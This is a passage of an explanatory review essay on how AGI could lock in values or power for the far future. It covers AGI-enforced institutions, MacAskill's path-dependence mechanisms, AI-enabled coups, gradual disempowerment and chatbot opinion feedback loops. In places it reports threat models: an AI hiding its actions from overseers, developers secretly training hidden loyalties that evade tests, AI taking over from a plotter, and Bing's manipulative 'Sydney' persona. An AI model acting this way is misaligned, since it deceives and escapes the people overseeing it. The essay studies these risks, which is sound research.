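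They doubt that surveillance would have to be so extreme. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building very destructive weapons or a rival military force, and from settling space outside its control. It probably would not have to censor ideas, since people with no power over its AGIs could not threaten it whatever they believed. Censorship might be necessary if some arguments could make the AGIs disloyal. People who could not rebel might still be able to change the system by voting, if the institution's goals allowed it.

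"AGI and Lock-in" is less sure about cybersecurity, because a hack might cause worldwide damage if one institution controlled everything. Copies in different cities will not all be lost in the same earthquake, but if they run the same software, they share its flaws. An unaligned AI that was more capable than its overseers might also hide what it was doing, so the institution might have to ban any AI more capable than its own.

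By definition, no rival state threatens the institution at first. Rivals might form later, and new technologies have sometimes helped societies with different values gain power. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman find it implausible that an invention could let a previously powerless group defeat an institution with any number of loyal AGIs.

### Distant colonies and aliens

The ageing Sun will probably kill all complex life on Earth within one or two billion years. To last longer, an institution would have to settle elsewhere or engineer a way to prevent this. A few nearby solar systems would be enough for it to survive, and they could exchange messages within several years. If it spread across the galaxy, a question to a central judge could take tens of thousands of years to arrive, so distant colonies would need their own copies of the original minds and an agreed procedure for settling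 differences if they met again.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such distances are compatible with lock-in if each expedition's values are stable. But with many colonies, even a rare failure is likely to happen somewhere. If each of a million colonies had an independent one-in-a-million chance of drifting, the chance that at least one drifted would be about 63 per cent. Neighbouring colonies might be able to contain it, but in Hanson's model of the race to settle space, a colony that came to care only about expanding quickly would be the hardest to catch.

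An alien civilisation could be at least as powerful as the institution when they first met. If territory could always be defended, both could keep their values. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not predict what would happen if attacks could succeed. The models they cite suggest that such a meeting is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions favourable to aliens. Aliens are therefore unlikely to disturb an institution within a few million years but could well do so within a trillion. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of space would leave only a few dozen galaxies within reach, and an institution that controlled all of them would be safe from outsiders.

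### How confident the paper is

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider their arguments about storage and outside threats solid. On alignment and drift, they know of no specific, credible objection to total stability, but they cannot show that they have found and ruled out every source of drift.

They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth for millions of years, since it could give up economic growth and new technology entirely. They give at least a 20 per cent probability that stability over trillions of years is feasible, and think it more likely than not if aliens do not interfere.

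To have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, an institution with a constant annual risk could have only about a 1 in 100 million chance of permanent failure each year. For a trillion years, the figure would be about 1 in 100 trillion. A century-long trial could not come close to confirming either figure. Engineers can calculate how long data will last because they understand how hardware fails, but nobody has a comparable theory of how minds change their goals. The paper's argument that drift can be prevented therefore depends on having many different safeguards, and it would fail if a single flaw could defeat them all. However, an institution that learned from its mistakes might reduce its annual risk over time, which could keep the total risk small.

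### Getting to dominance

Dominance supports most of the other steps in the argument. It excludes rival states and gives the institution time to solve alignment and the resources for surveillance. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mostly assume dominance, claiming only that a world government, or something similar, would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted one.

Alignment is easier when nobody is competing, but the founders might need aligned AGI to defeat their competitors. A country racing for dominance could not spend ten years testing each system, so it might take power with AGIs that it did not fully understand. An agreement among the major powers would avoid the race, but each would have to trust the others not to cheat before the new institution was strong enough to stop them.

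The institution would not have to be permanently stable from the start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that it could first secure itself for a few decades and use that time to develop more reliable AGIs. It would still have to survive those decades, when its AGIs would be least reliable and some former rivals might still know how to fight.

The founders would also have to decide whether the AGIs should obey them or pursue a fixed goal. If the AGIs obeyed the founders, the institution's goals could change whenever the founders changed their minds or one of them seized control from the others. Choosing a fixed goal would mean giving up the power to revise it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that almost nobody might be willing to create an institution on those terms.

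## Can the future be fixed without a single permanent ruler?

The institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe needs support from most of the world's powers, and its founders must give up the right to change their minds. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought in August 2025, MacAskill drops both requirements and describes several ways events this century might shape the far future. Some would work without a world ruler, and some without anyone trying to make anything permanent.

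He wrote the essay to answer the objection that the effects of everything except extinction "wash out", meaning that they eventually make no predictable difference to how good things are.

### Three conditions in place of "lock-in"

MacAskill rejects definitions of "lock-in" that leave out a dictator who could repeal his laws but never will. Defining it as a state that is very likely to persist doesn't work well either, because the result depends on how much detail is used to describe the state. "A free and prosperous society" might last for thousands of years while almost everything in it changed, and few people would call that locked in. A very detailed description would wrongly exclude a society trapped in an endless cycle of booms and busts.

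He also found, while drafting the essay, that the word confused readers and could make them underestimate what smaller changes achieve. He therefore asks whether an effect meets three conditions:

1. **Path-dependent:** it could easily have failed to happen if history had gone differently.
2. **Extremely persistent:** it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that is long.
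3. **Predictable in value:** it should change how good we expect the future to be, even very far ahead.

These conditions correspond to contingency, persistence and significance in MacAskill's earlier framework. In *Here Are The Pathways*, the founder of Formation Research accepts that MacAskill's term might be more precise, but keeps "lock-in" because it is easier to remember. The post also counts anything that stays stable for centuries as lock-in, a far lower bar than MacAskill's persistence condition.

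The third condition is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose the first people who stop ageing hold power for a million years. They might cling to the prejudices of their youth, or they might learn from their mistakes and become wiser than any mortal. If both outcomes seem equally likely and equally important, the arrival of immortality would greatly affect the future without changing its expected value. MacAskill could reply that we may still be able to judge who would be better to have in power when ageing stops. That is plausible when the choice is between a sadist and an ordinary politician, but much less so when both are ordinary politicians.

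### More control over the future

MacAskill's first group of mechanisms would remove limits that have stopped people from controlling what happens after them. People die, they cannot choose their successors' values precisely, and they cannot build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes.

AGI-enforced institutions address the last of these limits, and they need not govern the whole world. Two countries could design all their military and police AIs to obey a treaty between them. Each would need a way to check the other's systems, which MacAskill thinks would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AGI's goals from its neural weights. Both sides might want such a treaty because it would spare them the losses of a war. But inspecting a country's known robots would not rule out hidden ones, so the treaty would also depend on finding every factory and computer that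 could produce a secret army.

To show what very long lives could do, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely. Copies of Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. This addresses Sandberg's findings better than a cure for ageing would, because the copies would replace the ambitious colleagues who remove most dictators. But a perfect copy of Stalin would share his desire for power and his suspicion of everyone around him. The regime would be stable only if the copies cared more about Stalin's aims than about which of them was in charge.

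The makers of new minds could also choose what those minds want. MacAskill expects most new beings after AGI to be AIs, and thinks parents may eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator could then fill his country with citizens designed to approve of him, and would not need Caplan's secret police.

The design of new minds could lock in values even in a free society. MacAskill recalls Max Planck's view that science advances largely because older scientists die and a new generation with better ideas grows up. If moral progress works the same way, it depends on new minds that nobody has pushed too hard toward existing opinions. If parents and companies each gave new minds the accepted morals of the day, they could end that process without any central plan. But Caplan expected parents to want many different things for their children. In that case, designed successors would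 preserve the present range of disagreement rather than a single creed.

Finally, people might learn to edit their own beliefs and desires. Fanatics are the most obvious candidates to do this, but MacAskill also expects everyone else to face social pressure to do it. A community might treat a permanent, unshakeable disgust at some condemned opinion as proof of good character. Some edits would be self-protecting, such as a desire to obey a particular teacher and to keep that desire. Even people who fixed nothing permanently might end up with very different beliefs and desires depending on which edits they made first, especially if their preferences were already inconsistent. MacAskill notes that this affects the long-term future only if the people who edit themselves also keep power for an extremely long time.

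### Fewer disruptions

The second group of mechanisms would remove the shocks that have upset earlier plans. History has always been in flux, but MacAskill compares it to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably for a while and then settles in one slot. The comparison shows only that the flux could end, so he still has to explain what would end it.

Technological maturity could help fix the future because it would end upheavals from new inventions. These would become rarer even before then, as fewer discoveries remained. Advanced AI would also help leaders foresee natural disasters and avoid blunders. But better forecasting would help challengers too, so it protects a ruler more reliably from bad luck than from an equally well-advised rival.

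Concentrated power, which removes competitors, is another source of persistent path-dependence. A world dictator would not necessarily fix the future, since he might later give up power or think hard about his values. MacAskill still counts a dictator's rise as persistently path-dependent because it makes permanent entrenchment more likely. He also thinks it would push the future in a fairly predictable direction, because people who fight their way to absolute power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, and because nobody can make a dictator answer a moral argument he dislikes. MacAskill cites only two articles on the psychology of dictators for the claim about personality. The loss of open debate is the stronger reason, because it would affect a well-meaning dictator as well.

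The last mechanism, defence-dominance, means that holding territory takes much less effort and fewer resources than conquering it, so it works only if there is more than one power. A footnote in Forethought's edition of the full essay series gives nuclear weapons as an example, because they deter even a much stronger country from attacking, although they protect nothing directly. Past periods of defence-dominance ended when somebody invented a better way to attack, as with castles and trenches. For borders to last indefinitely, defence would have to remain easier until there was nothing left to invent.

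### Dividing the stars

MacAskill thinks defenders would more likely than not have the advantage in wars between star systems, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to send everything across many light-years and aim at targets whose positions it knew only from years before. The defender could move its assets at random, surround the system with dust, or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker hoped to gain.

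The dust and the distance together help the defender. A fleet launched from ten light-years away at half the speed of light takes 20 years to arrive, but the light from its launch takes only ten, so the defender has up to ten years' warning. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the warning shrinks to about five weeks, but hitting a grain of dust at that speed is like setting off a bomb. The attacker must therefore choose between a slow approach that the defender can see coming and a fast one that might destroy its own ships.

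This does not show how much stronger an attacker would have to be to win. An empire of a thousand star systems might accept terrible losses to take one more. The defender might also prefer large, fixed power stations around its star, which would be more efficient than scattered moving ones but much easier to hit.

*In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict in space favours the side that takes the initiative through offensive action. The paper is about states that can use deterrence and arms control to reduce the danger, so its claim can be true near Earth and false between stars. But if attackers have the advantage near Earth, a fair division of space is harder to achieve, because one country could stop its rivals from launching at all. The advantage of defence between stars would then protect whatever that country had gained by force.

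If nobody can take a star system from its owner, the first allocation matters greatly. Suppose there are 1,000 systems to divide, and country A has 60 per cent of the world's wealth but 10 per cent of its people. Suppose also that A would create 1 unit of value per system, while everyone else would create 10.

| Rule for the first allocation | Systems for A | Systems for others | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
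| First to arrive keeps the system, and A launches first | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Auction, with bids in proportion to wealth | 600 | 400 | 4,600 |
| Equal share for each person | 100 | 900 | 9,100 |

Nobody governs all of space under the last two rules, and the officials who choose between them might consider only fairness or revenue. Their choice could still affect the value of the future for as long as the owners keep their systems. Trade might move some systems to people who would use them better, but what each side can offer depends on what it received at the start. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that because resources could be divided among groups, the future need not be either nearly perfect or nearly worthless.

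Fixed borders alone do not fix values. MacAskill accepts that ideas could still spread between star systems, and that people could change their minds even if no territory changed hands. To lock in values, each owner would need one of the mechanisms in his first group, such as an AGI-enforced constitution or designed successors. The strongest case for lock-in without a world ruler therefore combines borders that outsiders cannot break with stable values in each territory.

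A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that several undying powers with conflicting values might fight until one destroyed the others, or evolve by natural selection, which would leave the future as open as the evolution of life on Earth. Defence-dominance is the natural reply to the first possibility, but it only partly answers the second. While unclaimed stars remain, the groups that expand fastest will gain a larger share, as in Hanson's model of the race to settle space. Once every star system has an owner, groups can no longer grow by taking from each other, though competition inside each territory could continue. Natural selection might therefore help decide which values get locked in, even if it stops soon afterwards.

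MacAskill thinks all this could happen soon after an explosion in technology, because sending small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total output. One minute of that output equals nearly 40 million years of humanity's present energy use, so the race to other stars would have to wait until somebody had built industry on a vast scale in space.

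A lasting agreement on how to divide the stars may be hard to reach. Fin Moorhouse, who co-wrote two essays in the same series with MacAskill, agreed in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that people should not expect binding international treaties on space to hold. He still thinks the subject is worth studying, partly because some useful policies do not depend on treaties.

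### Lock-in escape velocity

Like Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, MacAskill thinks a regime could become permanent in stages. He imagines a world government that can secure its position for only ten years. It uses those years to find a way to stay in power for another 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", after the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine added more than a year to life expectancy every year, even before anyone had cured ageing.

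Whether this works depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10 per cent in every term, the chance of surviving *n* terms is 0.9ⁿ, which falls toward zero. If the risk starts at 10 per cent and halves each term, the chance of surviving forever is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81

The table compares these cases with a regime whose risk never improves and stays at 10 per cent every decade.

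| Time since taking power | 10% risk every decade | 10% risk every term | 10% in the first term, halving each term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (1 term) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 70 years (3 terms) | 48% | 73% | 83% |
| 310 years (5 terms) | 4% | 59% | 82% |
| 10,230 years (10 terms) | almost 0 | 35% | 81% |
| 1.3 million years (17 terms) | almost 0 | 17% | 81% |
| 1.3 billion years (27 terms) | almost 0 | 6% | 81% |

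A footnote in Forethought's edition gives the general rule. If h(s) is the risk of losing power at time s, the chance of surviving until time t is

S(t) = e^(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

A regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its total risk of ending, added up over all time, is finite. A steadily falling risk must therefore fall faster than 1/t. When each term is twice as long as the last, a constant risk of 10 per cent per term means that the yearly risk halves from one term to the next. That is roughly 1/t, which is slightly too slow. If the risk per term also halves, the yearly risk falls to a quarter of its previous level each term, which is fast enough.

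The middle case gives the regime a 17 per cent chance of lasting more than a million years, so a regime that is certain to fall eventually could matter a great deal on MacAskill's definition. But that case is very generous, because the regime's risk of falling is only about 1 in 6 million a year by the seventeenth term. If some danger that it could not remove kept the risk at 1 in 100,000 a year, its chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 22,000.

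History offers little evidence that the risk keeps falling. In Sandberg's data, dictators became safer as they eliminated rivals, but their risk later began to rise. The Soviet Communist Party had about seven decades to secure itself and still lost power. MacAskill's argument depends on AGI arriving during one of the early terms and giving the regime tools that earlier rulers lacked. If AGI were 20 years away, a government would have to survive only two terms to get them. He therefore thinks that a regime can probably already reach escape velocity, and that the point of no return may come before the technology that makes power permanent.

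A regime could also entrench more over time. A group might at first secure only its own position and later entrench particular laws. A world that agreed on a few minimal moral rules might be led, step by step, to entrench many more.

MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have fixed some of their values for an extremely long time. Their Constitution helped liberal ideas survive and gain influence for more than two centuries. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence, and AGIs then enforce institutions based on those ideas, the founders will have steered the far future in a direction they wanted. Yet many of them owned slaves, and later Americans abolished slavery and gave women the vote. The surviving values would be those that later generations chose to keep, so those generations would deserve much of the credit.

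### A third of the variance

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. If three equally important coin tosses decided how good the future would be, and one took place this century, learning its result would remove a third of the original variance.

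He attributes most of the reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering humanity, so those other causes must account for more than a sixth of the original variance. The estimate is consistent with either a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything or near certainty that it settles a third. It also doesn't measure how much people can influence the outcome, since some of what is settled may turn out the same way whatever they try.

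He bases the figure on judgement rather than a model. His essay cites forecasts on the website Metaculus that gave AGI a 77 per cent chance of arriving by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He also sees a more than 1 in 3 chance that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid acceleration in which AI drives its own improvement, starts within ten years. He expects such an explosion to help concentrate power. Governments might also set up mass surveillance to protect people from new weapons, which could also protect the governments' own position.

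Longer lives would give rulers a selfish reason to entrench themselves. A leader who expects to die in 20 years has to care about an ideology or a dynasty to plan a thousand years ahead, but one who expects to still be alive then only has to care about himself. Superintelligent advisers could tell him how to stay in power. Longer lives would considerably strengthen the lock-in argument's premise that rulers have a motive to entrench themselves, though they would also give a leader's rivals a stronger reason to remove him early.

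In *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) claim more modestly that lock-in or some similar lasting effect is at least as likely this century as extinction. In 2022 MacAskill put the chance of civilisation ending this century, excluding AI takeover, at no more than 1 per cent, so someone could accept the comparison and still think lock-in unlikely.

A questioner in the Moorhouse thread found longtermism unhelpful because it requires people to believe their actions could have effects for millions of years. Moorhouse replied that he was certainly not confident of this, but found it plausible enough to affect priorities when somebody can explain how a decision would have a systematic long-run effect. He added that most of Forethought's topics could matter enormously within our lifetimes. That is a good reason to study them, but it doesn't support the claim about millions of years.

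### Is extinction a special case?

MacAskill argues that extinction is less special than many longtermists suppose, because somebody else might take our place. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. The chance of a replacement is then

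0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

Preventing extinction is worth 75 per cent less than it first appears if replacements would on average be as good as we are, and 37.5 per cent less if they would be half as good. It would do harm only if they were more than a third better than us.

The evidence for both figures is thin. For the first, MacAskill cites *What We Owe the Future*, where he argues that humans evolved about 66 million years after the dinosaurs died out, and the Earth should stay habitable for several times that long, so another intelligent species would have time to evolve. But human-level intelligence has evolved here only once that we know of, and we would not exist to notice if it hadn't. MacAskill also warns that whatever killed every human might make the planet hard for other complex life to live on. The figure for aliens relies on models by S. Jay Olson and by Hanson and colleagues,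 which use very little data to estimate how common expanding civilisations are.

MacAskill's argument about AI takeover does not depend on these figures. If AI disempowered or killed humanity, it would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks we cannot predict which civilisations will be better therefore has no long-term reason to prevent a takeover. Most people do think a civilisation run by such AIs would be worse than a human one. He asks why they should trust that judgement but refuse to compare a world dominated by the United States with one dominated by China. One answer is that human futures may resemble one another far more than any of them resembles an AI's. MacAskill replies that human futures probably also vary dramatically in value, which depends on how far people's moral views would converge.

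MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but would lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. If survival without that government is worth 100, the expected value of the future is 0.99 × 100 = 99 without it and 95 with it. Someone who cared only about preventing extinction would choose the government, even though it would make the future worse on average. If another civilisation might replace ours after extinction, the expected value without the government rises slightly, to 99.75.

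In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Millwood questions the special status of extinction on different grounds. Preventing extinction now has a massive effect on the distant future only if the risk is high today and later becomes permanently very low. Otherwise, prevention only delays it. A regime must meet the same condition to reach escape velocity, except that the risk is losing power rather than dying out. Anyone who thinks saving humanity this century would matter in a million years already believes that at least one feature of civilisation, its safety, can become extremely persistent.

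## What routes to lock-in have recent studies described or measured?

Several of the mechanisms in MacAskill's essay need technology that nobody has built, such as uploaded minds or interstellar fleets. Three works from 2025 examine nearer-term routes, involving AI that could replace soldiers and workers or that already answers people's questions. The works on coups and on gradual loss of influence rely on history and incentives, without new measurements. The third, on chatbots, includes a mathematical model, simulations and an analysis of real conversations from a period of only about a year.

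### Seizing power without followers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove a check on coups, even in an established democracy, by doing the jobs of the people whose cooperation a coup requires. A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on his orders, soldiers to obey them, and officials to keep the government running afterwards. Any of them can refuse, warn the government or wait to see who wins.

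Suppose a plot needs the support of 20 commanders who decide independently, and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along. The chance that all 20 do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI system held those posts, they would probably all decide the same way, so the chance that all 20 go along might be 90 per cent. But this uniformity could also protect a country, because if the developers had successfully trained the system to reliably refuse unlawful orders, every copy would refuse them.

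Much therefore depends on whom the AI obeys. A president or a military leader could replace human staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally, and later use them to ignore a court or cancel an election. People who run an AI company might also secretly train a system to favour them in ways that ordinary tests do not reveal, then sell it to the army. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also worry that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to build up power until they could take over.

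They propose that AI companies set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent bodies. They also propose that governments set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. For example, suppose a coup needs control of three military systems from different suppliers, and each system has a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden loyalty to the plotters. If the suppliers are independent, the chance that all three contain one is 0.1 per cent. If all three suppliers built on the same underlying model, it could be as high as 10 per cent.

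A plotter would also have to trust the AI with enough force to defeat the state, and he would have removed the people who might have kept it under control. If its goals differed from his, it could end up in charge instead of him.

A successful coup would not by itself produce lock-in. An AI that obeys one man may have nobody to obey after he dies, so the plotter would face the same succession problem as Caplan's dictators. To make his power permanent, he would have to live indefinitely or give the AI goals it would keep without him. He would also have to hold off other countries long enough to reach what MacAskill calls escape velocity. Loyal machines would protect him from his own colleagues during those years, but the argument that such a coup could succeed does not show that he could complete these later steps.

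### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to lock-in that nobody has to plan. Economies, governments and cultures now serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think it may matter more that all these systems would stop working without human labour and thought. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

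People in a rich country can reliably buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and because customers earn money from their own work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI could do nearly all work more cheaply, most income would no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A company that kept humans in charge of its decisions might lose to faster competitors. Students would also have less reason to train for jobs that AI was about to take, which would make employers even more dependent on AI.

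People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose ordinary consumers buy 70 of the 100 units an economy produces each year. If output grows to 2,000 units and they buy 140, their consumption doubles but their share falls from 70 per cent to 7. The rest might go into vast computing projects that don't benefit them. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until many could no longer afford necessities.

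Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection in which wages rise while some tasks still need humans, then collapse before automation is complete. People might therefore see little reason to object while they still had the power to act.

Governments have also needed their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. In South Korea and Taiwan, autocratic governments invested in education, which Kulveit and colleagues say helped turn both into democracies about two generations later. States that live on oil revenue can more easily neglect their citizens, and a state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do the same. It could also replace police officers, who might refuse to fire on a crowd, with AI. Norway is a partial counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still needs its citizens' taxes and work, so it does not show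 what would happen if a government needed neither.

Ideas have similarly depended on people. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems could create ideas and pass them on to one another, a destructive ideology might survive without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and manipulative personality called Sydney. Users' posted conversations and journalists' articles about it became training data for later models, and other companies' models could then adopt a similar personality after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can spread between models without anyone planning it, though people can still suppress it, and developers now usually adjust their public models to do so.

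People's loss of influence might be irreversible because they would also lose the means to regain it. Workers could not strike effectively if nobody needed their work, and consumers could not organise an effective boycott if they had little money to spend. People could ask the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but they would then rely on a government that no longer needed them. AI companies could meanwhile use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss could be effectively permanent and might end in human extinction. They propose some ways to slow or avert it, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

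This differs from the value lock-in MacAskill described in his book. Humans would permanently lose control over what happens, but the AI systems that replaced them might go on competing and changing forever. It also casts doubt on the contingency premise, because competition might push every society to the same end whatever anyone did. Kulveit and colleagues must therefore hope that the incentives they describe are strong but resistible.

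### Would people fight back?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. He argues that they leave out conflict and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He also criticises the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects smaller harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses.

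Jedlička points out that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. A forecast about AI could instead help prevent what it predicts. If millions of people expected AI to make them powerless soon, they might organise against it while employers and governments still needed them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, whether or not the technology has arrived. He adds that trends could then branch, reverse or jump, so extending today's trends in a straight line is a poor way to forecast.

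Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They argue that pressure in one part of society spreads to the others. For example, companies would use their growing wealth to weaken the laws meant to restrain them. Their argument explains why resistance might fail, but does not show that it would.

Jedlička's objection is a stronger reason to doubt that gradual disempowerment will happen than to doubt that it would last. People have often forced changes on those in power, but always in societies that needed human labour, a condition that AI might remove. The historical record is therefore good evidence that people could resist during the transition, but much weaker evidence that they could reverse it afterwards. Jedlička still expects major conflict, and he includes lock-in among the social processes that could shape the future.

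Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of output, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how much of the widely read or watched material humans still create. If the first and third kept falling while the second kept rising, that would support their account of the trend. It would not show that the trend was irreversible, because people might use other kinds of power they still had to reverse it.

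### When a chatbot repeats its users' opinions

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study a feedback loop between people and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A model learns opinions from what people write and repeats them to its users. The users take the chatbot's agreement as independent confirmation, although it partly reflects what they had told it, and become more confident in those opinions. Their later writing then helps train new models.

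The paper generally defines lock-in as a set of beliefs or values becoming dominant and persistent. It mentions geocentrism (the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth) and slavery as the kinds of error on which a population may converge. People eventually gave up the first and outlawed the second, so a belief could meet this definition without affecting the far future. The paper's mathematical model uses a stricter definition, in which a belief becomes irreversible.

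In the model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown number. There are N − 1 users and one AI. In each round, every user makes a slightly inaccurate measurement, and the AI combines all the users' beliefs and reports the result back to them. Users treat the report as new evidence, although it contains their own earlier beliefs. The outcome depends on

g = (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's evidence as equally reliable as one's own. Each time old evidence goes from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by g. If g is 0.9, evidence that has made the trip 50 times has about 0.5 per cent of its original weight, so old errors fade. If g is 1.1, that evidence has about 117 times its original weight. New measurements can't outweigh it, and the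 group becomes ever more certain of a wrong answer.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group reaches the truth if and only if g is at most 1. They consider the condition for failure fairly easy to meet. With 100 users, both weights only have to be slightly above 0.1 for the group to fail.

That conclusion depends on how the AI treats a large group. If it gave each of the 100 users a hundredth of the weight, g would equal λ₂, and the group would go wrong only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The proof shows that the group misses the exact number, but not that it misses by much. An early average of 100 people's independent measurements is usually much closer to the truth than a single measurement, so getting stuck there might do little harm. Getting stuck would do more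 harm if everyone started with the same prejudice.

In the model, users also never realize that the AI is repeating them. Qiu and colleagues note that real people can check facts and that AI systems can learn from sources other than human opinion. They do not determine how much these influences would counteract the loop.

Their simulations used opinions in ordinary language instead of numbers. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The people started with views from a Reddit debate forum on four topics, such as whether a shrinking population is good for young people. In each round, the authority read everyone's views and issued a summary, and the people revised their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust it. A larger model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

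After up to 200 rounds, the opinions had gathered near 0.1 or 0.9 on all four topics. The average opinion on whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired from the US Supreme Court earlier rose from near 0.5 to around 0.9. Qiu and colleagues report that this convergence on extreme views held across eight runs.

Simple averaging should have left that group near 0.5, so something besides the mathematical model's feedback loop probably affected the result. The language model may have been biased toward one side, or its summaries may have overstated whichever side was slightly ahead. Because the same model simulated every person, they were also more likely to reason alike than 100 real people would be. New evidence about a topic normally gives people a reason to change their minds again, but the simulated people received none.

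### What real conversations showed

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT's models through a website. It covers about a year, with a four-month gap for GPT-4. They used AI to extract about 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arranged them in a tree, from broad topics to narrow ones. They focused mainly on the 2.5 per cent most concerned with morality, politics or religion.

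Their main measure asks how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tend to be on this tree:

D = 1 − log(average of T/B) / log T

T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and B is the number in the smallest branch that contains both chosen concepts. Suppose the tree has a million concepts. If every pair is so unrelated that only the whole tree contains both, T/B is 1 and D is 1. If the smallest branch containing each pair has 1,000 concepts, T/B is 1,000 and D is 0.5. If people only ever mention one concept, D is 0.

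Qiu and colleagues first tested whether diversity fell over time. The diversity of moral, political and religious concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo. When they included every subject, diversity fell in both groups.

They then looked at three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Most other influences on what people discuss change gradually, so a sudden change in the trend on one of those dates suggests that the new version caused it. The trend on the main measure turned downward on all three dates. Results on other measures were mostly similar, although the result for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update was less consistent.

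Finally, they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and estimated how each person's diversity changed after a version update, adjusting for the date, the person's language and other factors. The table gives each estimate in standard deviations of the variation that the analysis left unexplained. The p-value is the chance of seeing a change at least that large if updates had no effect.

| Measure of diversity | Estimated change per update | p-value |
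|---|---|---|
| Distance on the tree, all concepts | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Distance on the tree, without repeated templates | −0.04 | 0.35 |
| Distance on the tree, moral, political and religious concepts (main measure) | −0.11 | 0.07 |
| Depth in the tree, same concepts | about 0 | 0.98 |
| Variety of topics, same concepts | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Difference between conversations, same concepts | −0.11 | 0.03 |

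All six estimates are negative, but only two have p-values below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the largest are about a tenth of a standard deviation. The measures also overlap heavily, so the six estimates are not independent pieces of evidence.

A new version could also change what people talk about without any feedback loop, for example if it were better at writing code or answered political questions more cautiously. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occurred and call their evidence preliminary.

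Falling diversity is a poor measure of what people believe. Someone who asks only about tax in April may hold the same opinions as in March, and someone who asks about ten religions may become more convinced of his own. Even if opinions did become more alike, a fall over several months would be very weak evidence that the change was permanent, because a competitor might release a different chatbot or people might grow bored with the one they had. Astronomers eventually abandoned even geocentrism, which had dominated European astronomy for well over a thousand years.

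A better test would randomly assign people to chatbots that did or did not repeat prevailing opinions, then measure whether their beliefs still resisted contrary evidence after the experiment ended. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies. AI companies could run larger trials and repeat the analysis on their own records, which cover longer periods. Evidence that beliefs stayed fixed after the feedback loop stopped would be more relevant to lock-in than another decline in topic variety.

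### What developers say about changing their models' values

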